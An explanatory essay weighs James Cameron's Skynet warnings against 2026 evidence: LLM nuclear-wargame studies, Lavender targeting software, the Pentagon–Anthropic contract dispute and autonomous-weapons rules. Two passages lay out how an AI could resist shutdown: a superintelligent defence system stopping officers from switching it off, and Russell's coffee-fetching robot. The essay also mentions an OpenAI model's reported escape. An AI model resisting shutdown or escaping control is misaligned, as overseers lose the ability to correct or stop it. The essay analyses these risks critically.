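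A much larger study seems to contradict his. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Part of the gap arises because each game gave the players many chances to launch a nuclear strike. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest probably comes from the design, since the multiple-choice questions had no opponent who hit back and no territory to win.

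The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. Researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A general who asked such a system for advice twice might get different answers. The study had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether people would have been steadier or more restrained.

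League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) says the source of the escalation is still unknown. It might be the models' training or the way researchers set up the games. Either way, the experiments are weak evidence about real command systems, in which no chatbot is known to have authority to launch anything. They are more relevant to software that advises people. They also don't test Cameron's point about speed, because the players take turns and nobody tries to interrupt them.

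### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's targeting software is the real wartime example that people most often compare with Skynet. Gospel, launched in early 2021, sorts through a vast store of digitised intelligence and suggests targets for strikes. Lavender narrows down lists of potential targets, including people. An intelligence officer who used the systems told Kellman and Bahr's news agency that Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants.

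Both are decision-support systems, which propose targets for a person to formally decide on. The Israeli military says its analysts examine the suggested targets independently, together with high-ranking officers, and weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. But Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that early in the Gaza war they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target Lavender had picked. If that account is right, the review was close to a formality, another case of automation bias.

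That is a serious charge, but Cameron predicted an arms race in which AI makes combat too fast for people to stop. Hamas had no comparable system, so Israel did not have to keep up with an enemy's AI. If officers had only 20 seconds, it was because their own army had chosen to work that fast, and it could have slowed down.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The arms race half of the prediction fits events in the United States better. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's Claude models had been the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to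 drop the restrictions. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the appeals court's opinion.

By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said users of Maven, a system that helps the military analyse intelligence and find targets, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) were less sure that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but thought the new deals appeared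 to give it more control over how it uses the models.

A federal judge in California called the blacklisting retaliation (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*), but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

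Anthropic's outcome in the dispute was much like the one in the payoff table. It held back, its competitors did not, and it says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. This is good evidence for Cameron's "other guys" reasoning, at least among suppliers, but it isn't evidence that the Pentagon meant to let Claude run weapons by itself. The judges in the majority worried that an "overly constrained" model could shut down unexpectedly in the middle of an operation, which is nearly the opposite of Cameron's runaway battle.

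Much of the AI that the Pentagon added in 2026 is also fairly ordinary office software. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, could not connect to an inbox or build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). With a paid Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

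US policy allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can meet that requirement by deciding when and where to activate a weapon, without approving each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

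The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, including human-supervised ones that protect a ship or base from sudden attack. Cameron's point about speed already applies to these. Ships' crews have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades because a person aiming by hand would be too slow. Such weapons can also misidentify targets. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries mistook two allied aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. But each weapon does one narrow job, and its crew can switch it off.

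International rules are further away. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries at a week-long conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed launching them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The talks work by consensus, so a single government that expects to gain from building these weapons can block rules that would change the incentives to build them.

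According to the activists, armed drones that can strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflict zones, but not widely. These are the closest real weapons to the ones Cameron described, and the war in Ukraine shows why armies want them. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, so developers on both sides have added software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight, usually towards a target the operator has already picked. Each side is responding to the other, as Cameron expected. People lose control of individual drones for seconds at a time, but they still decide where to send them and can stop sending them.

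## Is Skynet the right comparison?

A "Terminator scenario" can mean a machine that pursues its own aims against people, as Skynet does in the films. It can also mean that people hand weapons to fast, fallible machines and lose control of events, which is most of what Cameron describes. The two dangers call for different precautions. Preventing a rogue machine is mainly a job for the engineers who determine what it will try to do, while governments can prevent the second danger by refusing to give such machines control of weapons.

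### Skynet, a false alarm and a superintelligence

In the Skynet story, people give a machine control of their weapons, and the machine then turns on them. A soldier from the future explains in the 1984 film that the defence computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", and that the system then came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. Audiences mostly remember the attack that followed, but Skynet could launch it only because people had given it control of the missiles.

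A false alarm can cause the same war without any hostility. Suppose Soviet engineers had wired their satellite system straight to the missiles in 1983, with no Petrov in between. Sunlight on clouds would have set off a nuclear strike. The computer would have been following its instructions exactly, so making it more obedient would not have helped, but a second sensor or a sceptical officer would have.

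A superintelligence in charge of defence is harder to classify. Suppose it is ordered to lose as few of its own country's cities as possible (all the numbers here are invented). Striking first would mean losing 40 cities, because the enemy would retaliate with whatever survived. Waiting would mean losing 100 if the enemy is about to attack, and none if it is not. The machine will therefore strike whenever it puts the chance of an attack above 40%. If the order also counted the enemy's cities, and 100 of those would be destroyed in either war, striking would mean losing 140 in total and waiting would mean losing 200 if the attack came, so the threshold would rise to 70%. A machine that put the chance of an attack at 50% would therefore start a nuclear war under the first order but not under the second.

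So far this is a reckless handover, because people gave the machine weapons and a badly written order. But suppose the estimate is 50% and alarmed officers try to switch the machine off. Under the narrow order, waiting loses 50 cities on average and striking loses 40, so stopping the officers helps to carry out the order. A machine that could stop them would then be rogue, even though nobody had built it to disobey.

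By this test, Cameron's main sentence in *Rolling Stone* is about a handover. GamesRadar quotes him as saying the danger arises "where you put AI together with weapons systems", and "you" means people. His remarks about short decision windows and a human in the loop are also about a handover. So is his 2023 prediction that the AIs will not call a pause, since a weapon with no instruction to stop can keep fighting without wanting anything. His point about human error fits neither danger, because a frightened officer could start a war without any AI.

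The rogue machine appears in Cameron's looser remarks, such as the one about developers "teaching paranoia". It also appears in his most hopeful speculation, that an AI might take nuclear weapons away from humanity as a family takes the car keys from an old man. That would be much better than what Skynet does, but a machine that disarmed governments against their will would still be acting on its own aims.

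### What AI researchers dislike about the image

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns against autonomous weapons, said in his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC that he had tried and failed to stop journalists from illustrating articles about them with pictures of the Terminator. He thought the pictures made the weapons look like science fiction when some were already on sale.

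The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, makes a broader complaint in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He calls it a myth that people should worry about AI becoming conscious or evil, and another that robots are the main concern. He worries instead about a very competent system whose goals differ from ours. Such a system would need an internet connection but no body.

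Other researchers reject the idea of a rogue machine. In a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that animals evolved a drive to survive and dominate, but that machines, which did not evolve, would not have that drive unless somebody built it in.

Russell replied in an online debate with the example of a robot built only to maximise its chance of fetching coffee. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, it has a 90% chance of succeeding. Preventing the interruption would raise this to 100%, so the robot will do it if there is no drawback. It would therefore resist being switched off even though it has no survival instinct. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

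LeCun's answer is more reassuring about a robot that fetches coffee than about a strategic defence system. An army has good reason to want a system that keeps working when someone tries to turn it off, because that person may be an enemy. The plot of *Terminator 2* is more plausible on this point than its reputation suggests. Skynet attacks because its operators try to shut it down, and a machine with a goal that shutdown would block could do the same without hatred or self-awareness.

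### What the shorthand is good for

The Terminator image has lasted because nearly everybody understands it, including generals. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". Kellman and Bahr explain this as the problem of technology that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the law. Selva compared such a weapon to a Terminator with "no conscience", rather than a malicious one. The next year he told senators that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. He used the films' rogue machine to argue against handing over that decision, and the phrase drew attention to a question that might otherwise have stayed in policy papers.

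The disadvantage is that people use "Skynet" for events with little in common. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who announced that "Skynet is Here" and that its name was Lavender, the Israeli software that scores people as possible militants. The worry about Lavender is that officers trusted it too readily.

In July 2026 the press revived Cameron's warning for nearly the opposite reason, after the OpenAI model escaped on 22 July, or "Skynet Day". The incident resembles the films in that software acted outside the limits its makers had set. It is much less like the war Cameron described, because nobody had given the model a weapon and no government had to respond within minutes. Kellman and Bahr also say the Skynet of the films is not imminent. But the incident weakens one easy reply to Cameron, that engineers can always contain a dangerous system.

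*WarGames* (1983) is a better comparison for most of what Cameron fears. In that film, some missile officers refuse to launch during a drill they believe is real, so the military replaces them with a computer. A teenager breaks into it and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer puts a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, much as exercise data had appeared on NORAD's real screens in 1979. Then, with no hostility toward anyone, it tries to launch real missiles to win the game.

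*WarGames* also shows that a film can work as a warning. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan in *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his top general whether somebody could really break into the military's computers. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The inquiry led to a presidential directive on computer security in 1984, about a month before *The Terminator* came out.

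### "I warned you guys in 1984"

Cameron probably didn't intend a warning of his own. He says *The Terminator* began in Rome in the early 1980s, when he had a fever and dreamt of a metal skeleton coming out of a fire. The dream explains where the robot came from, but not why the film includes a nuclear war.

That fear was much older. In an interview with Christiane Amanpour that CNN (2025) broadcast on 6 August, Cameron said he was eight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. His father brought home pamphlets on how to build a basement fallout shelter out of sandbags. Cameron read them with "growing dismay" that the world was really like this.

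He told Amanpour that *The Terminator*, made more than 20 years later, dealt with the idea of a nuclear holocaust. Then he added, "just for fun, I threw in artificial general intelligence". With that he nearly retracted "I warned you guys in 1984", at least as a claim about AI. Both remarks are offhand, and neither is good evidence of what he was thinking when he wrote the script. But his account suggests that he was frightened of nuclear war and used a computer because it was a good way to start one in a film. That fits the childhood story better than it fits the idea that he foresaw modern AI.

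He was also not the first to think of it. *WarGames* came out the year before *The Terminator*, and in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses nuclear missiles to blackmail humanity.

*Terminator 2* can more plausibly be called a warning, though mainly about nuclear weapons. Cameron told Amanpour that he tried to show what a multi-megaton weapon would do to Los Angeles, and he called the result a glimpse "through a keyhole into a nightmare". He has since said that science fiction has made nuclear apocalypse look "fun". That criticism could apply to his own series, where the war is mostly a reason for the chases. This may be part of why he wants *Ghosts of Hiroshima* to be hard to watch and to leave out geopolitics.

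### The next *Terminator* story

Near the end of the same interview, Amanpour asked Cameron about the relationship between science fiction and reality. He said he was having a hard time writing science fiction and had made little progress on a new *Terminator* story, because anything he thought of might be "overtaken by real events".

Cameron made this remark in the conversation that NTI hosted on Sunday 3 August 2025. CNN first showed the conversation three days later, and CNN's *The Amanpour Hour* (2025) repeated a shorter version on 9 August. Some reports have confused it with the *Rolling Stone* interview, which came out the same week.

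He did not say which events he meant. ComicBook's *Terminator Fans Get Bad News About the Franchise From James Cameron Himself* took him to mean the threat of nuclear war. That is possible, since the conversation was about nuclear weapons. But he had also just mentioned artificial superintelligence, and AI is the better guess. ComicBook recalls that in December 2022 he said a new film would probably focus more on AI and less on nuclear weapons and robots. In September 2024 he had sounded confident about the reboot, telling the magazine *Empire* that it was "more than a plan".

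By December 2025 Cameron was more hopeful again, but the problem remained. ARY News' *James Cameron gives major update on 'Terminator 7' without Arnold Schwarzenegger* quotes him telling *The Hollywood Reporter* that his biggest difficulty was how to "stay enough ahead of what's really happening to make it science fiction". Arnold Schwarzenegger, who plays the Terminator, would not return. No Film School's *The Wildest Takeaways from James Cameron's New Career-Spanning Interview* adds that Cameron wanted new characters and a broader treatment of "a time war and super intelligence", but says he was unlikely to direct. JoBlo's *James Cameron is gearing up to write a new Terminator script* reports that he had his notes together and was about to start writing.

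The film was probably still at an early stage in autumn 2026. On 29 October, Jackson (2026) reported in *Linda Hamilton On 'Terminator 7'* that Hamilton, who plays Sarah Connor, was surprised to hear that Cameron planned another one. She said the last film had not done well financially and added, "I'm out". We can infer little about the script from her answer, since Cameron had already said he wanted new characters.

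His difficulty with the story does not show that the apocalypse is getting closer. The story could feel dated because chatbots have made talking machines ordinary, or because readers already know about drones, and neither would bring a computer closer to controlling missiles.

### Cameron's seat on an AI company's board

In September 2024, Cameron joined the board of Stability AI, which makes software that generates images and video. Some writers find this hard to reconcile with his warnings. Roberts (2026), in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, thinks that Hollywood and Cameron himself should pay attention to the message of *Terminator 2*.

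Cameron's main reason for working with the technology is to cut costs. In April 2025 he told a podcast hosted by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, that studios would have to halve the cost of effects-heavy films to keep making them. He said he wanted artists to finish each shot twice as fast and move on to the next, not to lay off half of them. Popverse's *Avatar creator James Cameron is cautiously pro-generative AI* describes his position as support for a tool that assists artists without replacing them.

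In an interview that CBS (2025) aired on 30 November, Cameron drew the line at software that can invent an actor and a performance from a written prompt. "That's horrifying to me," he said, as quoted in TheWrap's *James Cameron Says Using Generative AI to Create Characters Is 'Horrifying'*. He called it the opposite of performance capture, his method in the *Avatar* films. Cameras record an actor's movements and expressions, which artists use to animate a digital character. The third *Avatar* film opens with a title card stating that its makers used no generative AI, according to RNZ's *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*.

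He also thinks the results are unoriginal because a model trained on existing work produces something like an average of it. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by filmmaker James Cameron on AI*, repeats his description of "all of human art and human experience put into a blender".

These views are reasonably consistent. Cameron accepts software that speeds up an artist's work but objects when it replaces the performer, so in both film and war he wants a person to keep the important part of the job. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because studios that can finish shots twice as fast may employ half as many artists, whatever he intends.

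Cameron's seat on Stability AI's board and the prospect of cheaper film effects have little bearing on weapons. They don't affect whether a president has ten minutes to decide or whether a computer controls missiles. A director of an AI company also has more reason to play down the technology's dangers than to exaggerate them, although making a product sound frightening can also make it sound powerful.

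Cameron's seat on Stability AI's board is in tension with his 2023 remark that developers who build AI for profit are "teaching greed". Stability AI is a business, so the remark applies to it too.
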